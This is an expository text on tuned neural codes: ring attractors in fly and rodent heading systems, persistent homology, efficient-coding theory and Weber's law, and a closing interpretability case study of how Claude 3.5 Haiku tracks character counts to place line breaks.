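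The ring is not obvious even in a complete wiring diagram. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* (Shan and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) shows that in a table of the synapses between E-PG and P-EN neurons, the circular pattern appears, as diagonal bands, only when the rows and columns are sorted by cell type and then by preferred direction within each type.

Their algorithm finds this order from synapse counts and cell types alone. It assigns each neuron a position in an abstract space and adjusts the positions until the distances between neurons predict how many synapses they share. The relation between distance and synapse count can differ for each pair of cell types. For the E-PG neurons, a projection of the resulting positions lies near a circle. The bands in the sorted table are uneven, so the symmetry is only approximate. But *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex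 reveals network motifs* reports that the connection pattern is consistent all the way around the ring, and that special neurons at the edges of the network may bridge what would otherwise be a gap.

### Head-direction cells in sleep

Rodents' head-direction cells are not arranged in order around a ring, so an experimenter cannot move their bump of activity by aiming a laser at one spot. Researchers can instead test for a ring attractor during sleep, when the animal neither sees landmarks nor turns its head. Adrien Peyrache and colleagues (2015) recorded head-direction cells in the thalamus and postsubiculum of mice during waking and sleep. Cells that fired together in waking mice also tended to do so in sleep, and cells with opposite preferred directions still tended not to fire together.

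Peyrache and colleagues used tuning curves measured while an animal was awake to decode a heading from its neural activity during sleep. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, this heading changed at about the speed of real head turns, and in non-REM sleep it changed much faster. The cells kept their relations to one another during sleep, which is strong evidence that an internal circuit coordinates them, although that circuit might lie in another part of the brain.

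### Finding a ring without knowing the heading

Researchers can also look for the shape of the activity before choosing a variable. They plot the population's activity in each of many short time windows as a point, with one coordinate per cell. If a single angle governs the activity, these points will lie near a closed loop.

The first step is to measure the distance between every two points. An embedding method such as Isomap can then plot the points in two or three dimensions. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours, adds up the lengths of the links along the shortest route between any two points, and places the points so that the distances between them match these path lengths as closely as possible. The plot may show a ring, but any such plot distorts the data, and a person may see a ring in a noisy cloud.

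Persistent homology replaces this visual judgement with a measurement. It links every two points that are closer than some threshold, and fills in a triangle whenever three points are all linked. It then raises the threshold and records when each hole appears and when it closes. Suppose the data consist of twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1:

| Distance threshold | Result |
|---|---|
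| Below 0.52 | Twelve separate points |
| 0.52 | Each point links to its two neighbours, and a loop appears |
| 1.00 | Points 60° apart link, and triangles fill in around the rim, but the hole remains |
| 1.73 | Points 120° apart link, and triangles cover the middle, so the loop disappears |

The loop persists from 0.52 to 1.73, which makes it a robust feature. Four noisy points that happen to form a square with sides of 0.2 also make a loop, but it lasts only from 0.2 to 0.28, when the diagonals link. To decide whether a loop lasts long enough to count as robust, researchers usually compare the longest-lasting loop with those in shuffled data.

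The method is sensitive to outliers. If we add one point at the centre of the circle, it links to all the others at a threshold of 1, and the loop disappears much sooner. A few unusual moments in a recording can therefore hide a ring, so researchers often have to smooth the data or remove the outliers.

Once a loop is known, it can be used as a decoder by giving each population state an angle based on its place along the loop. This angle is found without using the animal's heading, so it can match the heading only up to a choice of starting point and direction. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) applied this method to Peyrache and colleagues' recordings. The waking activity formed a ring, and the angle along it closely followed the measured heading. Activity stayed on the same ring in REM sleep, but in non-REM sleep it often left the ring and varied along more dimensions, so one angle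 describes the population less well then.

### Mice without sight or smell

An awake mouse can also lose its sense of direction if it has no landmarks. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, recorded from the anterodorsal nucleus, a part of the thalamus rich in head-direction cells. In blind mice, these cells had sharp, stable tuning, apparently because the mice used smell to orient themselves. When the experimenters rotated the floor without cleaning it, the cells' preferred directions rotated too.

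Asumbisa and colleagues then destroyed the blind mice's sense of smell with a chemical. Over a ten-minute recording, the head-direction cells no longer appeared tuned to direction. The same was true of sighted mice without a sense of smell in darkness, but their tuning was normal when the lights were on. Because the researchers could no longer identify head-direction cells by their tuning, they trained a classifier to recognize the distinctive timing of the cells' spikes.

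The activity still formed a ring, according to both Isomap and persistent homology. When Asumbisa and colleagues measured a new tuning curve for each full turn of the head, about every 25 seconds, the curves were sharp again. The preferred directions of all the cells drifted together over time, so averaging over ten minutes had blurred the curves and made the cells appear untuned.

The result fits the theory closely because, without landmarks, the connections keep the cells' relative preferences fixed, but nothing anchors those preferences to directions in the room. Besides noise, the drift came from the circuit underestimating the speed of rotation, as the decoded heading moved less than the head, especially during fast turns. The mice still had their sense of balance, so this experiment removed information about direction but not all sensory input.

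### A torus in grid cells

Grid cells allow a test with two variables. As the previous section explained, a two-dimensional attractor should confine their activity to a torus. Persistent homology can identify a torus by its two independent loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole, and by the cavity its surface encloses. A ring has one loop and no cavity, and a flat patch of floor has no loops or cavity.

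Richard Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded many grid cells at once in rats and found evidence that the joint activity of cells with the same grid spacing lies on a torus. Each cell was active mainly around one position on the torus. The cells kept these positions when the rat moved to a different environment and when it slept.

The ring in head-direction activity could simply reflect the fact that headings form a ring. The torus in grid-cell activity can't be explained the same way, because the rat's floor is not a torus. But any set of cells that fire on the same regular grid, each with a different offset, will trace a torus while the rat explores, whatever produces the grid. It is more informative that the torus persisted in sleep, when the rat's position could not have been driving the cells.

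### Circles in the mouse visual cortex

Rotating a picture also takes it around a circle, so the activity of cells that respond to rotation might form a ring even if the cells are not an attractor network. In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) looked for such a ring in recordings that Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues had made of mice viewing gratings and other images at many angles. Beshkov and colleagues averaged the responses to angles within about 3° of each other and applied persistent homology to the averages.

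The result depended on the distance measure. Straight-line distances usually gave three or more holes, with no consistent shape. Path lengths through neighbouring points, as in Isomap, gave a single circle for nearly every kind of image. The measures disagree because the responses lie on a strongly curved loop. Points far apart along such a loop can be close in a straight line, which cuts across the gap, while a path through neighbouring points follows the curve.

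The circle appeared in the combined activity of all the recorded cells, including those with no clear tuning. Among smaller groups, cells that preferred one direction usually formed a circle. So did cells that responded equally to angles 180° apart, but their loop closed after half a turn, so each point represented two opposite angles. Untuned cells and cells that responded strongly to two angles 90° apart mostly formed no loop. The 90° group may have failed partly because it was small, since the 100 most extreme cells of this kind formed a circle in 14 of the datasets.

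Recovering the circle reliably took about 1,000 cells and more than 60 angles. Vision experiments commonly use only eight angles, so they could miss the circle. Beshkov and colleagues point out that head direction is easier to sample, because a turning head passes through every angle in between. Asumbisa and colleagues recorded an average of only about a dozen head-direction cells per blind mouse.

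The visual cortex result is also a different kind of evidence, because Beshkov and colleagues chose images that varied only in angle and averaged the responses by angle. Any smooth response that distinguished all the angles would have produced a closed loop. They think the images are more likely than an attractor to drive this structure.

### From a ring in the data to a ring in the wiring

A ring that persists without sensory input can still originate outside the recorded cells. The thalamic nucleus in which Asumbisa and colleagues found a ring receives head-direction signals from the brainstem side of the circuit and from the cortex, and thalamic cells of this type rarely excite each other directly. The ring there is therefore probably a copy of one that other cells maintain. Determining whether recorded cells maintain a ring or copy it requires interventions like those in flies, where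 changing the E-PG neurons' activity moved the bump and blocking their output destroyed it.

One visible ring can also contain several circuits. Researchers first described the zebrafish compass as a single ring, but AlphaGalileo's *Neuroscience*, a press release about later work, reports that three functional rings share one anatomical layout. Their bumps can overlap perfectly, so an image of their combined activity would show only one bump. The other rings can be detected through the cells that shift the bump, because these cells respond to both heading and turning speed.

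In mammals, tuning curves can give some clues about the wiring. Duszkiewicz and colleagues recorded irregularly tuned inhibitory cells in the mouse postsubiculum. When a landmark moved, the tuning of these cells rotated together with that of the ordinary head-direction cells around them. To compare such different curves, the researchers broke each one into Fourier components, which are waves with one, two, three or more peaks around the circle.

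Individual inhibitory cells differed greatly. Some had most of their power in the second component, with two peaks 180° apart, and others in the third, with three peaks 120° apart. Yet the average spectrum of all 427 inhibitory cells matched that of the local head-direction cells rather than that of head-direction cells in the thalamus, which have broader tuning curves.

Random connections can explain this. Suppose an inhibitory cell adds up the activity of many head-direction cells with the same curve f, preferred directions θ_j and weights w_j:

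r(θ) = Σ_j w_j f(θ − θ_j)

The size of its kth Fourier component is then

|R_k| = |F_k| · |Σ_j w_j exp(−ikθ_j)|

where F_k is the kth component of f. If the preferred directions are evenly spread and the weights are random and independent, the average square of the second factor is the same for every k from 1 up to the number of input cells. The average spectrum therefore keeps the shape of the head-direction cells' spectrum, while chance determines which components dominate in each inhibitory cell.

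Duszkiewicz and colleagues reproduced the mixture of shapes in simulations where a few of the random weights were much stronger than the rest. They also used light to release the thalamic head-direction cells from inhibition. This changed the firing of the inhibitory cells in the cortex by the same amount at every heading, which suggests that their tuning arises locally. The match with random wiring shows that cells in a head-direction circuit can follow the same angle as their neighbours without having a place on the ring, but it does not prove that the real connections are random.

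## Efficient-coding theory: predicting how tuning curves are spaced

Ring-attractor theory describes populations of identical, evenly spaced tuning curves, but many real populations are uneven. Number cells, for example, have wider curves for larger numbers. Efficient-coding theory predicts such unevenness from how often each value of the variable occurs.

### A single cell with a limited range

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays along sensory pathways recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. For example, a cell with eight distinguishable response levels can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits at a time. If it is at one level half the time and divides the rest equally among the other seven, it conveys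 only 2.4 bits, so its redundancy is 20%.

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, applied this idea to cells in the fly's eye that respond to contrast. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, explains the argument. If the cell is too sensitive, most contrasts drive it to its maximum and it cannot tell them apart. If it is not sensitive enough, it rarely uses its upper range. With little noise, the cell conveys most when it uses every level equally often, which requires

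r(c) = r_max ∫ p(c′) dc′, integrated from the lowest contrast up to c

where p(c) is how often contrast c occurs. The integral is the fraction of contrasts below c, so a contrast higher than 90% of those the fly meets should produce 90% of the maximum response. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common.

Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, computed this curve, and found that the cells' responses lay close to it. The match is impressive because the curve's shape came from the scenery, not the cells. *Theoretical analysis of the information carried by the contrast response functions* (2009) reports that the same principle works for several cell types in cats and monkeys, but that some cells in the monkey's retina, thalamus and visual cortex are less sensitive to contrast than it predicts.

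Barlow later wrote in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that his hypothesis had overemphasized compression and saving neurons, but had been right that the statistics of the environment matter.

### Stretching an even population

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, extended the principle to a population of tuned cells. They start with identical curves h(u − n), one at each whole number n, which overlap so that their sum is nearly constant. They then stretch and squeeze the axis:

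h_n(s) = g · h(D(s) − n)

The function D(s) counts the cells with preferred values up to s, and its slope d(s) is the density of cells around s. The gain g sets the height of the curves and may also vary with s. The curves are closer together and narrower where d(s) is larger, and neighbouring curves overlap by the same amount everywhere.

Stretching changes the Fisher information in a simple way. Squeezing the curves by a factor d makes their slopes d times as steep, and Fisher information depends on the squared slope. Raising the gain multiplies the squared slope by g² and the Poisson noise variance by g, which leaves a factor of g. The result is

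I(s) ≈ d(s)² g(s) × constant

The next step is to choose d and g to maximise the information that the responses give about s. This is hard to calculate exactly, so Ganguli and Simoncelli maximise a lower bound on it, which depends on the average logarithm of the Fisher information:

maximise ∫ p(s) log[d(s)² g(s)] ds

with ∫ d(s) ds = N and ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R

The limits are the number of cells, N, and the average number of spikes from the whole population, R. Using a Lagrange multiplier for each limit and setting the derivatives to zero gives

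2p(s)/d(s) = λ₁ and p(s)/g(s) = λ₂ p(s)

so that

d(s) = N p(s) and g(s) = R

The logarithm makes the optimal density proportional to frequency. Doubling the density around a value adds the same amount of information whether it starts with two cells or two hundred, so each extra cell adds less where there are already many. At the optimum, an extra cell would be equally useful anywhere, which requires p(s)/d(s) to be constant.

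Tuning width therefore varies as 1/p(s). The discrimination threshold, the smallest change that an observer can reliably detect, also varies as 1/p(s), because it is proportional to 1/√I(s). Each cell covers an equal share of the probability, so all cells have the same average firing rate. The stretching function D(s) is N times the fraction of values below s, the same curve that Laughlin found in a single cell.

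In this result, the inverse relation between width and density is an assumption that Ganguli and Simoncelli built into the stretching. They reasoned that if some amount of overlap is best, it should be best at every density. Without this assumption, the problem has no simple solution.

### Ten units from 1 to 150

Suppose a variable runs from 1 to 150 and small values are more common, with p(s) ∝ 1/s. For the probabilities to add up to one,

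p(s) = 1/(s ln 150) = 1/(5.01 s)

The fraction of values below s is then ln s/ln 150, so D(s) is a logarithm and the preferred values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. If ten units cover the range, with one at each end, each preferred value is 150^(1/9) ≈ 1.75 times the last:

1, 1.7, 3.0, 5.3, 9.3, 16, 28, 49, 86, 150

The variable falls between 1 and 1.7 as often as between 86 and 150. If the ten units were evenly spaced on a linear axis instead, the second would be at about 18, and 57% of occurrences would fall between the first two units.

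The threshold varies as 1/p(s), so with the same frequencies it is proportional to s. This is Weber's law, in which the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the value. Someone who can just tell 10 from 11 should just be able to tell 100 from 110.

We can also estimate the size of the threshold by counting spikes, as in the section on decoding. Suppose each curve is a bell on the logarithmic axis with a σ of 0.55 times the gap between units, so that the curves sum to a nearly constant total. Each spike then gives an estimate of the value with an error of about 31%. If the population fires 20 spikes, the error falls to about 31%/√20 ≈ 7%, which is 0.7 at a value of 10 and 7 at a value of 100.

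The range needs a lower and an upper limit, because the total of 1/s is infinite if the range extends to zero or to infinity. Raising the upper limit from 150 to 1,500 would put the ten units a factor of 2.25 apart, but they would still be evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis.

### Tests on orientation, number and sound

Researchers have long known that people judge horizontal and vertical lines more precisely than oblique ones. Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli (2011) compared this precision with how often each orientation occurs in photographs. Horizontal and vertical edges were the most common, and people discriminated orientations best around them.

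Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, made this comparison quantitative. They measured local orientations in 816 photographs and predicted that thresholds would be inversely proportional to how often each orientation occurred, fitting only the overall scale. The prediction closely matched the thresholds that Girshick and colleagues had measured.

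The evidence from cells is more mixed. In a sample of 79 cells from the monkey's visual cortex, all responding to the centre of gaze, horizontal and vertical preferences were overrepresented, as predicted, but the data did not include tuning widths. In a sample of 2,598 cells from cats, this overrepresentation was smaller than predicted, and tuning was narrower for horizontal orientations but not for vertical ones. Ganguli and Simoncelli suggest that the cat cells may differ because many responded to parts of the scene far from the centre of gaze. In the monkey, such cells as a group had shown almost no bias toward particular orientations.

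The same paper tested four other variables: the frequency of a sound, how fast its loudness fluctuates, how fine a visual pattern is, and the speed of a moving image. For these, the theory accounted for 40% to 69% of the variance in tuning width. A power law with two more free parameters did only slightly better, so most of the remaining variance is scatter from cell to cell that no smooth rule would fit. The cells' maximum firing rates also varied widely. The theory requires that these rates have no systematic relation to the cells' preferred values, and Ganguli and Simoncelli found none in the two datasets where they could check.

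Cell density matched the prediction less well. It was closer to the prediction than to an even spread, but deviated significantly for three of the four variables. The exception was speed, which is a weak test. The frequency of each speed in natural scenes is hard to measure, so Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred it from people's thresholds. The speed comparison therefore tests whether cells and thresholds agree, but not whether either reflects the environment. Sampling is another problem, because experimenters often search for cells with stimuli from the middle of the usual range.

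Number cells in monkeys fit the logarithmic case, since cells that prefer larger numbers have wider tuning curves and are rarer. The theory also accounts for the curves' lopsided shape, because stretching the axis gives each curve a longer slope on the side where cells are sparser.

The missing part is p(s), the frequency of each number. It is hard to say how often a monkey sees three things rather than thirty, and the answer depends on what counts as a group. Written numbers are easier to count. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, extracted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 from web pages and found that their frequency fell as s^−0.77. This is close enough to 1/s to predict strong compression, but the threshold should grow about sixfold between 10 and 100, instead of tenfold as Weber's law predicts.

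### Biases in perception

An observer should use knowledge of which values are common, as the Bayesian decoder does, and this usually pulls estimates towards those values. Yet people often see a line slightly off vertical as more tilted than it is, a bias away from vertical, the common value. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker (2015) showed that efficient coding can produce both kinds of bias.

Suppose the brain represents s on the stretched axis, where all values are equally common and the noise is the same everywhere. An error towards a rare orientation covers more degrees than an equally large error towards a common one, because the brain devotes less of the stretched axis to each degree of rare orientations. When we convert the errors back to degrees, their average is therefore shifted away from the common orientation. An observer who minimises the squared error averages over the possible orientations,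 which adds a second shift of the same size. For small noise, the total is

bias ≈ −σ(s)² p′(s)/p(s)

where σ(s) is the typical error at s and p′ is the slope of the frequency curve. Since σ varies as 1/p, the same principle predicts both the thresholds and the biases.

For example, suppose horizontal and vertical orientations are three times as common as diagonal ones, with frequency varying as a cosine between them. At 22.5° from vertical, p′/p is about −0.035 per degree. If the typical error there is 3°, the line should look about 0.3° more tilted than it is.

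Noise in the stimulus has the opposite effect. If a pattern contains many short lines at slightly different angles, the uncertainty about their average is symmetric in degrees, and knowing which orientations are common biases the estimate toward them by +σ²p′/p, where σ is now the noise in the stimulus. Girshick and colleagues had found that more variable patterns looked closer to horizontal or vertical than less variable ones, as this predicts.

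The formula does not explain every bias. With p(s) ∝ 1/s and an error of 10%, it predicts that people overestimate numbers by about 1%. But people tend to underestimate large numbers of dots, especially when they see the dots only briefly. The formula assumes small noise and ignores the ends of the range, so it may not apply to such cases.

Efficient spacing could also spare the brain from storing p(s) separately. If preferred values are dense where values are common, a decoder can estimate s by averaging the preferred values, weighting each only by how well it explains the spikes:

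ŝ ≈ Σ s_n P(spikes | s_n) / Σ P(spikes | s_n)

This kind of decoder gets its prior from the spacing of the tuning curves. In simulations by Ganguli and Simoncelli, its accuracy approached that of a full Bayesian decoder as they added cells. Unevenly spaced preferred values bias the ordinary population vector, which approached that accuracy only when cells fired very few spikes. The population vector may still suit some systems. In *Single trial Bayesian inference by population vector readout*, Fischer, Shadron and colleagues (2024) used mathematical analysis and simulations to show that it can approximate Bayesian estimates of a sound's direction in a model of the barn owl.

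### Other objectives give other spacings

Maximising information is only one possible goal. A population could instead minimise the average squared discrimination threshold. Ganguli and Simoncelli show that the best density is then proportional to √p(s), the gain to 1/√p(s), and the threshold to p(s)^(−1/4). Other objectives give other exponents. The table shows how much this matters for the ten units from 1 to 150:

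| Frequencies and objective | Preferred values |
|---|---|
| All values equally common, either objective | 1, 18, 34, 51, 67, 84, 100, 117, 133, 150 |
| p ∝ 1/s, most information | 1, 1.7, 3.0, 5.3, 9.3, 16, 28, 49, 86, 150 |
| p ∝ s^−0.77, most information | 1, 2.6, 5.5, 11, 19, 31, 49, 73, 106, 150 |
| p ∝ 1/s, lowest average squared threshold | 1, 5.1, 12, 23, 36, 53, 72, 95, 121, 150 |

In all the uneven rows, units spread out as the value grows, so this pattern alone does little to identify the objective. Telling the objectives apart requires either a good estimate of p(s) or a second measurement, such as gain. In the 2016 comparison, the discrimination objective explained less of the variance in tuning width than the information objective, and it predicted higher gains for rarer values, which the cells did not have. Those results favour the information objective, but only for early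 sensory areas. An area that guides a particular action might serve a different objective.

The predicted thresholds also depend on the shape of the tuning curves. When every cell fires more as s increases, high values take the most spikes because they activate the whole population. The density that maximises information is still N p(s), but the best gain is lower for cells whose responses rise at low values. With p(s) ∝ 1/s from 1 to 150, the threshold would then grow less than fourfold between s = 10 and s = 100, so the same stimulus frequencies would no longer produce Weber's law, which requires tenfold growth.

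The frequencies of stimulus values also change with the surroundings. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, suggest that tuning curves may adjust slowly to stable frequencies while gains adapt within milliseconds to hours. This is plausible, but it makes the theory somewhat harder to test, because a poor fit to one set of frequencies could reflect adaptation to another.

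### Other explanations of Weber's law

A threshold is roughly the noise divided by the slope of the response. If responses follow log s and the noise is constant, the slope is 1/s and the threshold is proportional to s. If responses and noise both grow in proportion to s, the threshold is again proportional to s. Behaviour that obeys Weber's law therefore cannot show whether the underlying scale is logarithmic.

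Jose Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues (2019) found evidence for a different mechanism by training rats to report which ear received the louder sound. When both sounds became louder by the same factor, the rats were just as accurate but decided faster, and the whole distribution of decision times shrank by a common factor.

A simple model explains why. Suppose that cells for the left and right ears fire at rates r_L and r_R, each proportional to a power of the sound's intensity. The rat waits until one side is ahead by B spikes and then chooses that side. With Poisson firing, the odds of choosing left are

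(r_L/r_R)^B

If one rate is 1.2 times the other and B is 5, the rat is right about 71% of the time. Making both sounds louder makes the spikes come sooner but leaves the ratio unchanged, so accuracy depends only on the ratio of the intensities. The model produces Weber's law without a logarithmic scale or any reference to how often each intensity occurs.

This account covers decision times, which the efficient-coding derivation does not. Both could be true, since the accumulation model does not explain why firing rates follow a power of intensity. But if waiting for enough spikes can produce Weber's law, the law is poor evidence for logarithmically spaced tuning curves.

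Larger numbers could be harder to estimate even if they were not rarer, because a scene with more objects takes more information to describe. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, trained artificial networks to reconstruct images of 1 to 50 squares through a bottleneck of limited capacity. When they estimated the number of squares from the networks' internal activity, the errors grew steadily with the number, and a tighter bottleneck made different numbers harder to tell apart.

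### Many dimensions and the smoothness limit

The derivation above concerns a single variable. With several related variables, there are many ways to divide the space into equally probable regions, and Ganguli and Simoncelli note that the theory would need further constraints to specify one. Natural images vary in many ways at once, and responses to them may have no short description.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 cells in the mouse's visual cortex while the animal viewed 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice so that they could count only variation that repeated. They found the principal components of the responses, which are directions in activity space ordered by how much the responses vary along them. The variance along the nth component fell approximately as 1/n.

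If this slow decline continued exactly over 1,000 components, the first ten would account for 39% of the variance and the first hundred for 69%, so no small set of dimensions would capture the responses well.

Reducing redundancy as far as possible would make the decline slower still, since equal variance in every direction leaves no correlations to exploit. Stringer and colleagues proved that smoothness prevents this. A code is smooth if a small change in the stimulus causes only a small change in the responses. For a stimulus with d dimensions, the variance must fall faster than

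n^−(1 + 2/d)

The reason is easiest to see for a variable on a circle. The components are then Fourier components, and a wave with k cycles has slopes proportional to k, so it contributes k² times its variance to the average squared slope of the responses. Each k has two waves, a sine and a cosine, so k is roughly n/2. If the variance falls as n^−α, the total squared slope is proportional to

Σ n² · n^−α

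This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. With d dimensions, the number of waves with up to k cycles grows as k^d, so k grows as n^(1/d). The terms become n^(2/d − α), and their sum is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d, which equals 3 when d = 1. If α is lower, ever finer details of the stimulus dominate the slopes, and a tiny change in the stimulus can alter the responses completely.

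For natural images, d is large and the limit is close to 1. The measured exponent was about 1.04, so the responses had nearly as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. Stringer and colleagues also showed simplified images with eight or four dimensions, and gratings that varied only in direction. The measured exponents were somewhat above the corresponding limits of 1.25, 1.5 and 3. A recording of finitely many cells cannot prove what happens as n becomes very large, but the change with d is a strong test because the same theory predicted it for several sets of images.

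A short description is therefore most realistic when the stimuli vary in only a few ways. For a single variable at the limiting exponent of 3, ten components leave out less than 1% of the variance. But narrow tuning can spread even one variable over many dimensions, so counting dimensions can make a simple family look complicated. For example, a ring of head-direction cells with bell-shaped curves and a σ of 20° needs eight components to capture 97% of its variance.

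The opposite mistake is to fit one variable to responses that depend on many. An experiment that varies only a grating's direction will find a simple curve, although the same cells' responses to natural images vary along hundreds of dimensions. The curve correctly describes the responses to gratings but covers only a small part of what the cells encode.

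## Case studies of tuned features in trained networks

Gurnee and colleagues traced the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the tokens that produce it to the line break that depends on it.

### Counting the characters on a line

One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with the word "called", which brings the current line to 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line first. A shorter word such as "tin" would have fit. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

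To test the model systematically, Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The researchers had already used the aluminum prompt to find two features tied to the position on the line. To find the rest, they looked for features whose tuning curves varied smoothly and strongly with the character count, and ten met this criterion.

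Two or three of the ten features are active at a time. Rebuilding the activations from these features alone gives nearly the same six-dimensional curve as the average activations trace, with slight kinks at the features' directions.

The count is fairly rough at this stage. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among 150 possible counts using the activations after an early layer, and its typical error was 5 characters. The earlier linear fit (R² = 0.985) would have about the same error if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. A linear readout can therefore be about as accurate as one that allows for the curve.

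Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the dimensions that hold the curve by deleting them from the activations at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, they deleted the same number of random dimensions. The test can mislead if other features share the deleted dimensions, but they think this is unlikely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for sharing.

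The second test was the replacement mentioned earlier, in which the model's line breaks followed the new count. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count c:

x_new = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three neighbouring layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the two tokens' counts 6 characters apart so that they stayed consistent.

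The model builds the count from several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head makes this switch after about four tokens. Its output amounts to an estimate that multiplies the number of tokens by their average length, about four characters, and adjusts the result if recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual.

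Each head in the first layer alone moves the activation along nearly a straight line, but the heads switch at different distances from the line break, so their sum bends. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The model recomputes the count at each token rather than keeping a running total, as a ring attractor does when it adds up turns, so it has no bump of activity that could drift.

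Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a new section in listings of code changes. To test this account, the researchers inserted "@@" in the aluminum prompt. These heads attended to it as well, and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly came from code or served as separators, and pairs that the heads attended to more tended to disrupt it more.

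### Why the curve ripples

The network represents the count, a single number, along a curve that winds through six dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight line with neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart, the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the activation for 1. Networks of this kind repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard length, which would squeeze the large counts together. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this problem but use up 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between these two options.

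Gurnee and colleagues derive this pattern for a simplified case in which the values lie on a circle. Suppose that each value should have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to all others. The inner product of the vectors for s and t is then f(s − t), where f has a narrow peak at zero. A symmetric function on a circle is a sum of cosines:

f(u) = a₀ + a₁ cos u + a₂ cos 2u + a₃ cos 3u + …

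Since cos k(s − t) = cos ks cos kt + sin ks sin kt, the following vectors have exactly these inner products, provided that none of the coefficients is negative:

v(s) = (√a₀, √a₁ cos s, √a₁ sin s, √a₂ cos 2s, √a₂ sin 2s, …)

Every cosine takes up two dimensions, and a narrow peak needs many cosines. If only five dimensions are available, the best approximation keeps the five that contribute most, which are the constant and the first two cosines. For a very narrow peak, their coefficients are almost in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2, so the similarity becomes

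f₅(u) = (1 + 2 cos u + 2 cos 2u)/5

| Difference between values | 0° | 36° | 72° | 104° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The peak is now wider, and the similarity swings below zero and back above it. These swings, which engineers call ringing, occur whenever a sharp signal loses its high frequencies. In a three-dimensional plot of the vectors, they appear as ripples in the circle.

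The character-count vectors show the same pattern. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have negative similarity, and counts still further apart have positive similarity again. The derivation also implies that a narrower peak should have larger secondary peaks. Consistent with this, the model's representation of the count becomes sharper from layer to layer and the secondary peaks grow. The fit is good, but a given number of Fourier components captures up to 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, partly because the Fourier version ignores the widening ranges.

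Ripples alone are weak evidence of how a network works. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, even though the simulation used no Fourier series. The same shape appears in the model's vectors for the rows and columns of a table. It seems to arise whenever many ordered values have to fit into a few dimensions.

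For the Fourier version, unlike rippled curves in general, one fixed matrix can slide the whole curve along itself. The matrix rotates the first cosine–sine pair by δ, the second by 2δ and so on, which turns v(s) into v(s + δ) for every s. The model relies on something very close to this.

### Comparing the count with the line width

To determine whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count with the line width. Another family of tuned features represents the line width at the line-break tokens. An attention head makes the comparison. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, then attends most to the earlier tokens whose results have the largest inner product with the current token's result.

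Before this step, the vectors for a count i and a width k are most alike when i = k, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25, as Gurnee and colleagues report. After one head's matrices have acted on them, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the best match is a width slightly larger than the count. The matrices have rotated one curve onto the other with a small offset ε, so the match is roughly

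f(i + ε − k)

The head attends most strongly when the line has ε characters left, whatever its width. With an offset of ε = 8, for instance, its attention would peak at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 92 on a 100-character line. Another head, picked at random from the same layer, showed almost no relation between counts and widths.

The comparison would not work if each quantity were represented only as a position on a straight line. The inner product would then just multiply count by width, so it would keep growing with the count, without any distinct change near the end of the line of text.

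Shifting a bump of activity around a ring is mathematically similar, since it also rotates each Fourier component by an angle proportional to its frequency. But a ring network applies small shifts repeatedly to follow a movement, while the attention head applies one fixed shift to compare two values. Character counts also have a first and a last value, so no rotation can match the two curves exactly over the whole range.

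One head is not enough, for much the same reason that one cricket neuron cannot give the direction of the wind. The output of the first head that the researchers examined is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets:

| Head | Where its output changes most (characters left) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

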